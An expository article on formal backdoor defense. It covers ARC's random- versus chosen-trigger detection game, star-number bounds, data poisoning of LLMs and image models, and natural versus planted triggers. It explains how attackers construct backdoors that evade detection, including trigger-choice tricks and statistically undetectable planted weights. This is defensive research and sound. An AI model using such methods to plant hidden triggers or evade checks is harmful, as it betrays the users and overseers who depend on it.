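# Why formal backdoor defense results need randomly sampled triggers

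## How does the backdoor defense game work?

A backdoor is a hidden modification to a machine learning model that changes its behavior on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. The person who planted the backdoor knows how to produce a trigger, while everyone else sees a model that passes its tests. Researchers study how attackers plant backdoors and whether defenders can find them, both through experiments and in theoretical computer science. In the theoretical work, they try to define the contest between attacker and defender exactly and then prove who wins.

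*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or refuse the loan. The bank tests it on cases the company never saw and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has built the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and it sells that change to applicants. The bank's tests miss this because almost no ordinary application contains the right digits.

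An attacker can also plant a backdoor without a contract with the victim, because language models learn from text on the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents can backdoor a model, whether it has 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) let the attacker change the model in any way. They proved that for many classes of functions, a defender can still detect the trigger, provided it is drawn at random rather than chosen by the attacker.

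### Static and runtime detection

A defender might try static detection, which means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without looking at any particular input, or runtime detection, which means deciding whether a given input is a trigger for a given model. The bank does static detection if it audits the classifier before using it, and runtime detection if it checks each application as it comes in. The runtime defender has a large advantage because, if an attack is under way, the input being checked is the trigger.

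Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection because static detection is sometimes infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient static test can find. Runtime detection is also enough in many settings. If the attacker can tamper with the model only once, a defender who flags triggers as they arrive can respond before they do harm. The bank, for example, can send a flagged application to a human.

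The defender's access to the model also matters. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the defender has the model's full description, such as every weight of a neural network. (Goldwasser and colleagues make clear that both terms describe the defender's access, because other writers use them for the attacker's.) Christiano and colleagues give their defender white-box access, which is generous, though a complete description of a function can still be very hard to understand.

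### The moves

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. This suits a loan classifier, which only approves or refuses. A language model produces long text, but ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests reading its output one bit at a time. It says the restriction to one-bit outputs probably makes no fundamental difference.

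The game begins with a fixed class of functions, F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size or all neural networks of one architecture. The attacker can only use functions in F.

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from F.
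4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f together with a fresh random input x from D, or f* together with x*. The defender must say which it is, by accepting (this is the original function) or rejecting (this is the backdoored one).

D describes ordinary use, so inputs that turn up often have high probability under D. The trigger comes after f and before f* because an attacker who could choose it freely could make f and f* interchangeable, and the defender could then only guess.

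In step 3 the attacker cannot pick just anything. The backdoored function has to be ε-valid, where ε is a small number that everyone knows in advance:

P( f*(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The first half limits how often the backdoor changes the answer on ordinary inputs. If ε is one in a million, then f and f* may disagree on at most a millionth of ordinary inputs, counted by how often they occur. The second half makes it a backdoor by requiring f* to change the answer on the trigger. Because f* differs from f on x*, the trigger itself counts toward the limit, so if x* has probability above ε, the attacker has no valid move.

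The defender receives a pair (f′, x′), with a full description of f′, the output f′(x′), and a supply of random inputs from D, each labeled by f′. If f′ is f*, the labels are f*'s, including the altered label on x* if x* is among the samples. The defender never gets a trusted copy of f, which would make the problem trivial because the defender could run both functions on x′ and check whether the outputs differ.

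The defender wins by accepting (f, x) or rejecting (f*, x*). The defender also wins automatically if given (f*, x*) when f* is not ε-valid, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing an invalid f*. Whatever the attacker does, the defender can win at least half the time by tossing a coin or by accepting everything. An attacker who keeps the defender's chance of winning at one half has hidden the backdoor completely.

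Christiano and colleagues call F ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins this game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Here δ is the chance of losing that the defender will tolerate. The attacker has unlimited computing time and knows everything about the detection strategy except the results of its coin tosses, so it can design D, f and f* around that strategy. In the formal definition, the attacker is shorthand for "for all" rather than an algorithm. The definition requires a single detection strategy such that, for all D and all f, the defender's chance of winning is at least 1 − δ, where one takes the worst possible f* for each x* and then averages over the random draw of x*.

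Averaging over the random choice of x* is the only part of the definition that makes the defender's task easier. An attacker with a perfect backdoor for one input in a thousand gains almost nothing from it, because x* will rarely be one of those inputs.

### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. A standard measure of this flexibility in learning theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. F "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, F contains a function that produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

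Threshold functions on a line, for example, have VC dimension 1. Each one returns 1 for every number below some cut-off and 0 from the cut-off upward. You can give a single point either label by moving the cut-off, but with two points, no threshold function labels the lower one 0 and the higher one 1.

A single-point indicator function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The class of these functions also has VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two different inputs. With 20-bit inputs the class has more than a million members, so a class can be large and still have a low VC dimension.

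VC dimension matters mostly because the number of samples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it. The usual formal model of learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees random inputs from D, labeled by an unknown function in the class, and has to produce a function of its own. That function should disagree with the unknown one on only a small fraction of inputs from D (approximately correct), and the learner should fail to achieve this on only a small fraction of sample batches (probably). A class is PAC learnable if a single method achieves this for every D and every function in the class, at any error rate and failure rate above zero. If the method also runs in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of those two rates, the class is efficiently PAC learnable.

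Indicator functions are easy to learn in this sense. Suppose the learner draws 500 samples. If one of them has the label 1, the learner knows the function exactly. If none does, the learner answers 0 everywhere, which is wrong on a single input. If that input made up more than 1% of D, 500 samples would miss it with probability below 1%. So the learner probably ends up with an error rate of at most 1%, which is enough to count as learning in this model. The model therefore allows mistakes on rare inputs, which are the only inputs where a backdoor can change the function's output.

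### Two rounds of the game, and the main theorem

Suppose F is the class of threshold functions on the line. The attacker picks a cut-off, and then x* is drawn at random from D. To change the answer at x*, the attacker has to move the cut-off past it, which also changes the answer at every point in between. The new function is ε-valid only if the interval between the old cut-off and x* has probability at most ε under D. Counting both sides of the cut-off, x* falls that close with probability at most 2ε. The defender can therefore accept every function without inspecting it, and loses only when the coin flip selects the backdoored function and x* also fell that close to the cut-off, which happens with probability at most ε.

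With indicator functions, the attacker nearly always has a valid move unless ε is tiny, but the defender still wins nearly every time. Let D be uniform over 20-bit strings, and let f return 1 only on some input z. The trigger x* is almost certainly a different input. The attacker replies with the function that returns 1 only on x*, which disagrees with f on just two inputs, z and x*. That is about two inputs in a million, so the move is valid for any ε above this. The defender rejects whenever the given function returns 1 on the given input. The backdoored function always returns 1 on its trigger, while the original function returns 1 on a random input about once in a million draws.

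Both defenses are simple, but richer classes require more thought. Christiano and colleagues proved that, in general, when the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence with which F is ε-defendable is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost always exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F).

For a class with VC dimension 1,000, the constants in their proof imply that some detection strategy wins at least 98.5% of the time if the attacker may alter one ordinary input in a million. If the attacker may alter one in a thousand, some attack holds every strategy to about 50%. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee therefore covers only backdoors that alter far less than a billionth of ordinary inputs.

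## What goes wrong if the attacker may choose the trigger?

We call the game described above the random-trigger game. The chosen-trigger game is the same except that the attacker picks x*. The backdoored function must still be ε-valid, and in the clean case, where the coin selects the original function, the defender still receives a fresh random input.

Letting the attacker choose the trigger can leave the defender no better than random guessing, even when the defender has unlimited computing time and the functions are very simple. This does not happen for every class of functions.

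Both halves of the ε-validity condition stay the same if we swap f and f*. So if an attacker may turn f into f*, an attacker who started with f* could have turned it into f.

An attacker who controls everything can create a backdoor by removing an exception from a function as well as by adding one. In the loan example, the company would usually start with an honest classifier and add an exception for applications with the right last digits. But it can also write a classifier that makes an odd exception for one application, present it as the original function f, and delete the exception to get f*. The two functions disagree on that application, so it can serve as x*. A defender who receives f* and x* will look for an exception at x* and find nothing, because the exception was in f. Christiano and colleagues call this existing backdoor removal.

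### Indicator functions with a random and a chosen trigger

Christiano and colleagues show how well the trick works with single-point indicator functions, where 1_z is the function that returns 1 only on z. As before, the inputs are the N = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and D is uniform. The attacker may then switch from any indicator to any other as long as ε is at least 2/N.

Suppose first that the trigger is random, the attacker has picked f = 1_z, and the defender again rejects whenever the output is 1. The defender loses only if the random input in the clean case, or x* in the backdoored case, is z. Each has probability 1/N, so the defender wins with probability 1 − 1/N, or about 99.9999%.

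Now let the attacker choose the trigger. The attacker picks two inputs a and b at random and sets

x* = a, f = 1_a, f* = 1_b.

This is a valid move, since f returns 1 on a and f* returns 0. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives the indicator of a random point and an independent random input. In the backdoored case, these are 1_b and a.

The two cases differ only when a = b, which happens with probability 1/N and makes the move invalid because f and f* are then the same function. Christiano and colleagues fix this by having the attacker replace f with the indicator of some other random point whenever a = b. The two cases then have exactly the same distribution, so every detection strategy wins with probability exactly ½.

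The attacker here plays at random, but the game is defined by the attacker's worst possible choice for the defender. The defender does no better under that definition, because if a strategy wins half the time on average over the attacker's random choices, then some particular choice holds it to half or less.

So the low VC dimension of this class, which protects the defender against a random trigger, guarantees nothing against a chosen one.

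### The coincidence a defender looks for

The same class goes from almost certain detection to none because the defender has to tell whether the function was built around the input. In the random-trigger game, the attacker learns x* and then builds f* around it, so f* depends on x*. In the clean case, the input is drawn independently of the function.

The indicator example shows this, because neither the function nor the input is suspicious by itself. If the attacker picks z at random, then f and f* are both indicators of uniformly random points, and x and x* are both uniformly random inputs. A defender who saw only the function or only the input could do no better than guess. But 1_x* appears together with x* in nearly every backdoored round and in only one in a million clean rounds.

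When the attacker chooses the trigger, the dependence is still there, but the defender cannot see it. The trigger x* = a now matches f = 1_a, but the defender receives either f with a fresh input or f* with x*. Neither pair shows any match, unless the fresh input happens to equal x*.

### Who picks, and when

Drawing the trigger at random protects the defender only if the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' version of the example, the trigger is drawn at random, but the attacker sees it before choosing f. The attacker can then set f = 1_x*, which brings every defender down to ½.

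Suppose instead that f = 1_z is drawn at random, and the attacker sees f before picking the trigger. The attacker sets x* = z and replaces f with the indicator of another random point. (To make the clean and backdoored cases match exactly, the attacker should also play an ordinary insertion, f* = 1_x* with x* different from z, once in every N rounds.) The defender can again only guess, even though the attacker did not choose f.

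The defender also wins if the attacker must choose x* before f is drawn at random. In that case f almost certainly returns 0 on x*, so the attacker has to answer with 1_x*, and the defender can reject every 1 as before.

| How f and x* come about | Defender's best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Attacker picks f, then a random draw gives x* (random-trigger game) | 1 − 1/N |
| A random draw gives x*, then the attacker picks f | ½ |
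| A random draw gives f, then the attacker picks x* | ½ |
| Attacker picks x*, then a random draw gives f | 1 − 1/N |

The attacker gains an advantage by seeing either f or x* and then choosing the other to fit it. In this example, even a free choice of trigger gives the attacker no advantage if f is random and still unknown when the attacker chooses. Christiano and colleagues call the order of moves in the published game the "key symmetry-breaking assumption."

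### Other classes that fail

The attack uses only single-point indicator functions, so it also works in any larger class F that contains them. The attacker takes D to be uniform and plays as above, ignoring the rest of F. The defender knows that F has other members but never receives one. So for n-bit inputs, if F contains every single-point indicator and ε is at least 2/2ⁿ, no defender can win the chosen-trigger game more than half the time.

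It takes very little to build an indicator function:

- A decision tree reads one input bit at each branching and ends at a leaf labeled 0 or 1. To single out z, it compares the bits with those of z one after another and ends in a 0 at the first mismatch. For 20-bit inputs this takes 21 leaves.
- A Boolean circuit can flip the bits that are 0 in z and join all 20 results with 19 AND gates.
- A single artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and returns 1 if the total reaches a cut-off, is also enough. Give weight +1 to each bit that is 1 in z and weight −1 to each bit that is 0 in z, and set the cut-off to the number of 1s in z. Only z itself reaches it.

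Small decision trees therefore fail here, although Christiano and colleagues have a very fast defense for them against random triggers.

The functions that a single neuron can compute on 20 bits have VC dimension 21. If the attacker may alter two ordinary inputs in a million, the constants in the proof by Christiano and colleagues imply that some defender wins more than 99.9% of the time against a random trigger. But if the attacker chooses the trigger, no defender can guarantee winning more than 50% of the time.

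### Why threshold functions survive

Threshold functions on a line and the indicators both have VC dimension 1, but an attacker who chooses the trigger gains much less from threshold functions.

Accepting every function was enough against a random trigger, but an attacker who chooses x* can put it right beside the cut-off every time. A defender who accepts everything then loses every backdoored round.

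But the attacker cannot put the trigger anywhere else. The move is ε-valid only if the interval between the two cut-offs has probability at most ε under D. Since x* lies in that interval, it must be close to the cut-off of f*, which the defender can determine from the function. So the defender should reject any input that some threshold function within ε of the given one would label differently.

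This catches every valid backdoor and raises false alarms only on inputs near the cut-off. Those inputs have probability at most ε on each side, so in the clean case the defender wrongly rejects with probability at most 2ε. The coin selects the clean case half the time, so the defender wins with overall probability at least 1 − ε. The defender who accepts everything in the random-trigger game has the same guarantee.

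Suppose the bank's classifier approves or refuses loans by a single cut-off on a 20-bit score, all scores are equally common, and ε is one in a thousand. The danger zone then contains at most 1,048 scores on each side of the cut-off. The company can sell approvals only to applicants already in that zone. The bank can send everyone in the zone to a human reviewer, which affects 0.2% of ordinary applicants.

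The functions f and f* are still symmetric here, since either threshold could have been the original. But the attacker has no trigger that is an ordinary input for f*, because x* is near the cut-off of both functions and random inputs rarely are. This differs from the case of indicator functions, where removing the special case at x* leaves a function for which x* is like any other input.

### A rule for any class

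The threshold defense extends to every class F of functions. Given a function f′ and an input x′, the defender searches F for a function that disagrees with f′ on x′ and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender rejects if there is one and accepts otherwise.

In the backdoored case, f itself is such a function, because ε-validity works in both directions. The defender therefore rejects every valid backdoor, whatever x* is and however the attacker found it. In the clean case, the defender goes wrong exactly when the random input lands where some function within ε of f disagrees with f. These inputs make up a "disagreement region". If the region has probability ρ under D, the defender wins with probability 1 − ρ/2. (A defender who does not know D has to estimate the distances between functions from samples, which means allowing slightly more than ε and accepting a small chance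 of a bad estimate.)

Disagreement regions come from active learning, a branch of learning theory where the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) defined a "region of uncertainty" as the set of inputs on which two functions can disagree while both fitting every example so far. A learner gains no information from labels outside this region, so they proposed requesting labels only inside it. The backdoor defender instead defines the region using functions close to f′, and treats no answer inside it as safe.

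Active learning also has a measure of how large the region can get, called the disagreement coefficient θ. The functions within ε of f can disagree with it only on a region of probability at most θε, so the defender's false alarm rate is also at most θε. *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) used the coefficient to bound how many labels a learner needs, and *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it for decision trees on a given set of data points. The coefficient is at most 2 for thresholds. For the indicator functions under a uniform D it is N/2, because every indicator is within 2/N of every other and the region covers all inputs. In that case the defender rejects every input and wins half the time.

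### Star number and VC dimension

Because the attacker picks D, the bound depends on the largest disagreement region that any D can produce. We can calculate this bound from the star number s, which is the size of the largest "star set" for F. A set of inputs is a star set if F contains a center function and, for each input in the set, another function that differs from the center on that input and on no other input in the set. Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that the largest disagreement coefficient over all distributions and all functions in F equals s. The disagreement-region rule therefore wins the chosen-trigger game with probability at least 1 − sε/2.

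A set is shattered if the class contains a function for every possible labeling of it. A star set requires only a fixed function and, for each point in the set, a function that changes that point's label alone. Every shattered set is therefore a star set, so s is at least as large as the VC dimension, but Hanneke and Yang point out that the VC dimension places no upper limit on s.

| Class of functions | VC dimension | Star number |
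|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 |
| Single-point indicators on 20-bit inputs | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Intervals on a line (1 inside, 0 outside) | 2 | infinite |
| Intervals of width at least 0.01, for inputs between 0 and 1 | 2 | 200 to 202 |

The star number of unrestricted intervals is infinite because an interval can shrink until it contains a single point. On a finite set of inputs, the star number grows with the number of inputs. A minimum width prevents intervals from shrinking this far. For intervals of width at least 0.01, if the attacker may alter one ordinary input in ten thousand, the defender wins at least 98.9% of the time against a trigger the attacker chooses.

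Decision trees are also safe if they are shallow enough. Suppose D is uniform and each tree reads at most five bits of any input. Two trees that disagree on x* read at most ten bits of it between them, and they also disagree on every input that matches x* on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 1/1,024 of all inputs, so if ε is smaller than that, the attacker has no valid move in either game.

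If the star number s is at least 2/ε, no defender can do better than ½. The indicator attack needs only a star set, with D uniform over its members. The attacker picks two members at random and uses the first as x*. It takes f to be the function that differs from the center on the first member, and f* to be the function that differs from the center on the second. These two functions disagree only on the two chosen members, so the bound follows with the same repair as before.

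If s is between 3 and 2/ε, the attacker can choose one member of the star set, give every other member probability ε/2, and give the chosen member the remaining probability. The attacker uses the same strategy on the other members. The defender can safely accept the chosen member, but learns nothing useful from the others and does best to reject them. The defender wins with probability at most 1 − (s − 1)ε/4.

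Up to a constant factor, the star number determines whether the attacker or the defender wins when the attacker chooses the trigger, just as the VC dimension does when the trigger is random. If the two numbers are close, letting the attacker choose the trigger hurts the defender only slightly, but if they are far apart, the defender loses nearly all its ability to defend.

The attacker's control over D also matters. Hanneke and Yang note that linear separators, which split a space with a flat boundary, have an infinite star number in two or more dimensions. But suppose D is fixed as the uniform distribution over a ball in d dimensions, and every boundary must pass through the center. Each separator then cuts the ball in half and cannot isolate a point. The disagreement coefficient is at most π√d, a bound by Hanneke that *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and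 colleagues, 2022) also uses. In nine dimensions, with ε = 0.001, the rule raises false alarms on less than 1% of inputs, and the defender wins more than 99.5% of the time even though the attacker picks the trigger.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies attacks and defenses in a related game with the same tradeoff. Its attacker may choose inputs but cannot change the distribution, while the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game chooses the distribution but cannot influence the trigger. The paper concludes that neither game is simply harder for the defender than the other.

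### The same limit in data poisoning

Balcan and colleagues give a very similar rule for a different attack. Their attacker corrupts up to a fraction η of the training data and knows in advance which test input to target. The learner may decline to answer, but its confident answers must be correct. It is confident only if every function in the class with an error rate of at most η on the corrupted data gives the test input the same label. The true function is one of these, so that label is correct.

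They also proved, by a symmetry argument, that no learner with this guarantee can be confident on more inputs. Suppose the true function is h, and another function h′ differs from it on the test input and on at most 2η of the training inputs. On the training inputs where the two differ, the attacker labels half according to h and half according to h′. The resulting data is within η of the honest data for each function. It is therefore consistent with either function being true, so any confident answer would be wrong for one of them. The learner can still be useful. For linear separators in nine dimensions, under the uniform distribution above and with a large data set, it stays confident on more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned.

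Their method for computing the answer carries over to backdoors. The defender labels a large sample with f′, adds many copies of x′ with the opposite label, and finds the function in F that best fits this enlarged sample. If that function disagrees with f′ on at most about an ε fraction of the original sample, the defender rejects. This avoids listing every function in F but requires training a new model for each input. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, object that this is generally impractical.

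Very flexible classes also raise a more basic problem. If two functions in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree on the test input, the learner of Balcan and colleagues must decline to answer. For a very flexible class this happens on almost every input, so the guarantee becomes empty. The backdoor defender fails in the same way when F contains every indicator function, since the disagreement region can then cover all inputs. Blum and Saless respond by changing the guarantee to a "regularized" one that is still meaningful for flexible classes.

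### Is defense impossible in general?

ARC argues in its companion post that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than chance, because the attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ. This argument is not quite enough, because it is easy to find two threshold functions that nearly agree, yet the defender still wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

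The short argument leaves out the fresh random input that the defender receives in the clean case. Suppose the rules also changed so that the defender received x* in both cases. The attacker could then take any two functions within ε of each other, choose x* to be an input on which they differ, and toss a coin to decide which function to call f. In both cases the defender would receive the same input and be equally likely to see either function, so it could only guess. Thresholds would then fail too, as would every class with two such functions. In the random-trigger game this change would make no difference, because x* and the fresh input have the same distribution.

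Which version is more realistic depends on who sends inputs to an honest model. If the bank's classifier is honest and the applicants are ordinary, few applications fall near the cut-off and the threshold defense works well. If dishonest applicants can send an honest classifier many borderline applications, they control the false alarm rate, and the bank's reviewers may end up reading every application.

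In the chosen-trigger game, ARC's remark holds for classes that are rich enough to single out individual inputs, as most classes of practical interest are. A neural network that reads bits can single out an input with one neuron, as long as the other neurons can pass the result along. For the defender to have a chance against these classes, some restriction on the attacker has to replace the random draw, and ARC lists several candidates. The rules could require that f be learned from a dataset, limit how much computation the attacker can use, or let the defender see the attacker's computations. They could also let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs that meet some formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

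## Can a planted backdoor be told apart from rare natural behavior?

Suppose the bank finds that its classifier approves every application for an amount ending in 417, even hopeless ones. The outside company may have planted this behavior and sold the digits to applicants. But the training data may also have contained a few large, safe loans that happened to end in 417, and the classifier may have learned the pattern from them without anyone intending it. The weights could be identical in both cases, so inspecting them can't show whether the behavior was planted.

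A definition of "planted" has to compare the suspect model with something else, and Christiano and colleagues compare it with the original function f. In the random-trigger game, a deviation counts as planted if the attacker changed f to fit an input drawn independently of f. An exception that f already had counts as clean, even in the rare rounds where the defender receives f with an input where that exception occurs.

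### Comparison with honest training

Goldwasser and colleagues base their definition on the training algorithm the client asked for, called Train, rather than on an original function. The attacker secretly runs a different algorithm, which returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. The attacker can use the key to produce triggers, by taking any input and finding a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the attacker's classifiers from Train's. Normal behavior therefore means whatever Train's classifiers usually do, including their mistakes.

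Honest classifiers make plenty of mistakes that an attacker can use. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and ordinary training tends to leave many of them. Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between these and planted backdoors:

- An attacker can plant a backdoor even if Train always returns classifiers with no adversarial examples. The result passes every efficient test as one of Train's robust classifiers, yet every input has a nearby one that gets the wrong answer.
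- Anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, while a planted backdoor requires the key.
- The client can verify that the company ran Train exactly as specified, and the backdoor can still get in through the random numbers that Train uses.
- The attacker has to change the input much less. For inputs made of d numbers, natural adversarial examples take a change of about √d, and planted ones about d raised to some small power. With a million numbers and a power of 0.1, that is roughly 4 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

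Holding the key to a planted backdoor doesn't always give its owner an advantage over anyone else. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### Poisoned data and natural features

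Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues asked the same question about training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Their attacker alters a small share of the training images, for instance by pasting a red square onto them and labeling them "dog," so that the trained model classifies any image with a red square as a dog. Many defenses treat the altered images as outliers and try to remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this can't work without assumptions about the data or the attack.

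Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They kept the original labels, so each altered image was a fairly plausible, correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model toward answering "cat." A model trained on the unaltered dataset behaves similarly with tennis balls: it will answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a small one to a picture of something else. To flag the hats but not the tennis balls, a detector needs a criterion that distinguishes the two.

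This argument rests on examples, not a theorem, but its logic is hard to dispute. If an attack and an innocent history can produce the same dataset, no procedure can use the dataset alone to determine which one happened. Khaddaj and colleagues found that each existing defense they examined relies on an assumption. For example, some assume that the trigger is small, which rules out a hat. Others assume that poisoned images are separate from clean ones in the network's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can avoid that separation.

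One defense assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k such images, where the output measures the model's confidence in an image's dataset label. The strength of the feature is then g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. A working backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the model does badly on the attacker's labels without poisoned training images and well with them. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defender would have no reason to target the planted one first.

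Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the poisoned data, normally half of it, to estimate how much each training image affected each prediction. They then measured how often a poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a clean one, where 50% is chance. The figure was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 61% for the eighth, in which the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of that data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets raised the figure to 99%. But they diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned images separately, and a real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

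The full defense, which doesn't need that list, removes the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the troublesome setting) and trains again. This raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76%, depending on the attack, to 83–85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 3 points. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71% against one of the others.

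These results support the assumption for standard attacks on one small dataset, but the strongest feature in a dataset need not be planted. On an unpoisoned dataset, the same procedure would remove the images with the strongest natural feature.

Christiano and colleagues note that this work stays within data poisoning. The attacker in their setting can rewrite the function directly, in which case there may be no poisoned images to score. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that poisoning creates a region in the network's internal feature space that many input patterns besides the original trigger can reach. These alternative triggers keep working after state-of-the-art defenses are applied, and a standard method for generating adversarial examples can find them. The attacker caused them but didn't choose them and may not know they exist, so they are neither natural nor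 planted in the usual sense.

### Comparison with a benign model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) requires the defender's final answers to be essentially those of a "canonical" model, a benign one generated independently of the suspect model. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide whether anyone tampered with the suspect model.

If the bank's 417 rule came from honest training, the four standards treat it differently:

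| Standard | What the suspect model is compared with | Status of the natural 417 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random-trigger game | The original function | Clean, because the original function already had it |
| Honest training | The usual output of Train | Clean, if Train produces such rules about as often |
| Strongest feature | Other features in the training data | Flagged, if no other feature is stronger |
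| Canonical model | An independent benign model | No verdict, but it disappears unless the benign model has it too |

### Triggers in normally trained networks

Two studies from the early 2020s found a great many natural triggers in image and text models that are small by today's standards.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams try to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed collection. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. False alarms increased as the scanner searched for larger triggers, and at a limit of 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted ones, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean models. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels that resembled a junco's eyes and beak made an ordinary ImageNet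 model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird.

Liu and colleagues proposed calling a trigger natural if it consists mostly of the features that separate the two classes anyway, as the junco patch does. Adding this test to an existing scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. The test depends on a trigger's features inside the network, so a trigger that an attacker built from junco features could pass it.

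Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched more widely in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They downloaded 56 models trained on clean data (40 for classifying images, 14 for processing text and two for analyzing computer code). They then used optimization to search each model for the kinds of triggers used in 20 published backdoor attacks, counting an image trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. They found at least one trigger in every model and 315 in all, while the best existing scanner found 65.

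In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of the 50,000 validation images to be assigned to a single class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. The success rate depended strongly on the kind of trigger. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, small patches worked 88% of the time on average, but subtly warping the image worked only 32% of the time. Covering half the picture with part of another one had the highest success rate, nearly 100%, which Tao and colleagues say is not surprising.

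They traced the triggers mainly to the training data. Triggers they fitted to three networks also worked on differently designed networks trained on the same data, in most cases more than 70% of the time. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare a trigger for a model without having access to it.

Finding these triggers took a deliberate search with access to the models, and ordinary inputs seldom contain them, so a runtime defender who flagged them would raise few false alarms. They are a serious problem for static detection, because finding a working trigger doesn't show whether anyone planted it.

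### A backdoor that honest networks also contain

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for one class of neural networks, the weights carry almost no information about whether someone planted a backdoor. This holds even for a defender with unlimited computing time. The networks have the form

M(x) = g(Ax).

The input x is a list of n whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The first layer, A, is a table with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries are independent random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them. The rest of the network, g, can have many layers and learn freely, as long as it is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it roughly preserves the distances between points. This rules out further layers that compress the data, so the design suits networks that turn images into lists of numbers for comparison better than ordinary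 classifiers.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker changes only how A comes about:

1. Draw a key z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1 at random.
2. Draw each row of A from the normal distribution, but only from among the rows whose product with z is almost zero, at most about √n · 2^(−n/m).
3. Train the rest of the network honestly.

Since Az is almost zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax. The network therefore gives nearly the same output on x + z as on x, for any x. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision. The holder of the key can take any input, change every number in it by one, and leave the output almost unchanged. This differs from the backdoors discussed so far, where a small change to the input flips the answer. Here, a change that should affect the output barely does, which could cause a false match in a system that compares images.

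Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference between backdoored and honest networks by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They show that this distance is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Any test therefore flags nearly the same percentage of backdoored networks as honest ones, however long it runs.

Let N(A) be the number of keys for a table A, meaning lists z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. The planting procedure produces each table with its normal probability multiplied by N(A), then rescaled, so tables with many keys come up more often than they normally would. But N(A) hardly varies from one table to the next. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this by showing that the average of N² is only slightly larger than the square of the average of N, so the reweighting changes the probabilities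 very little.

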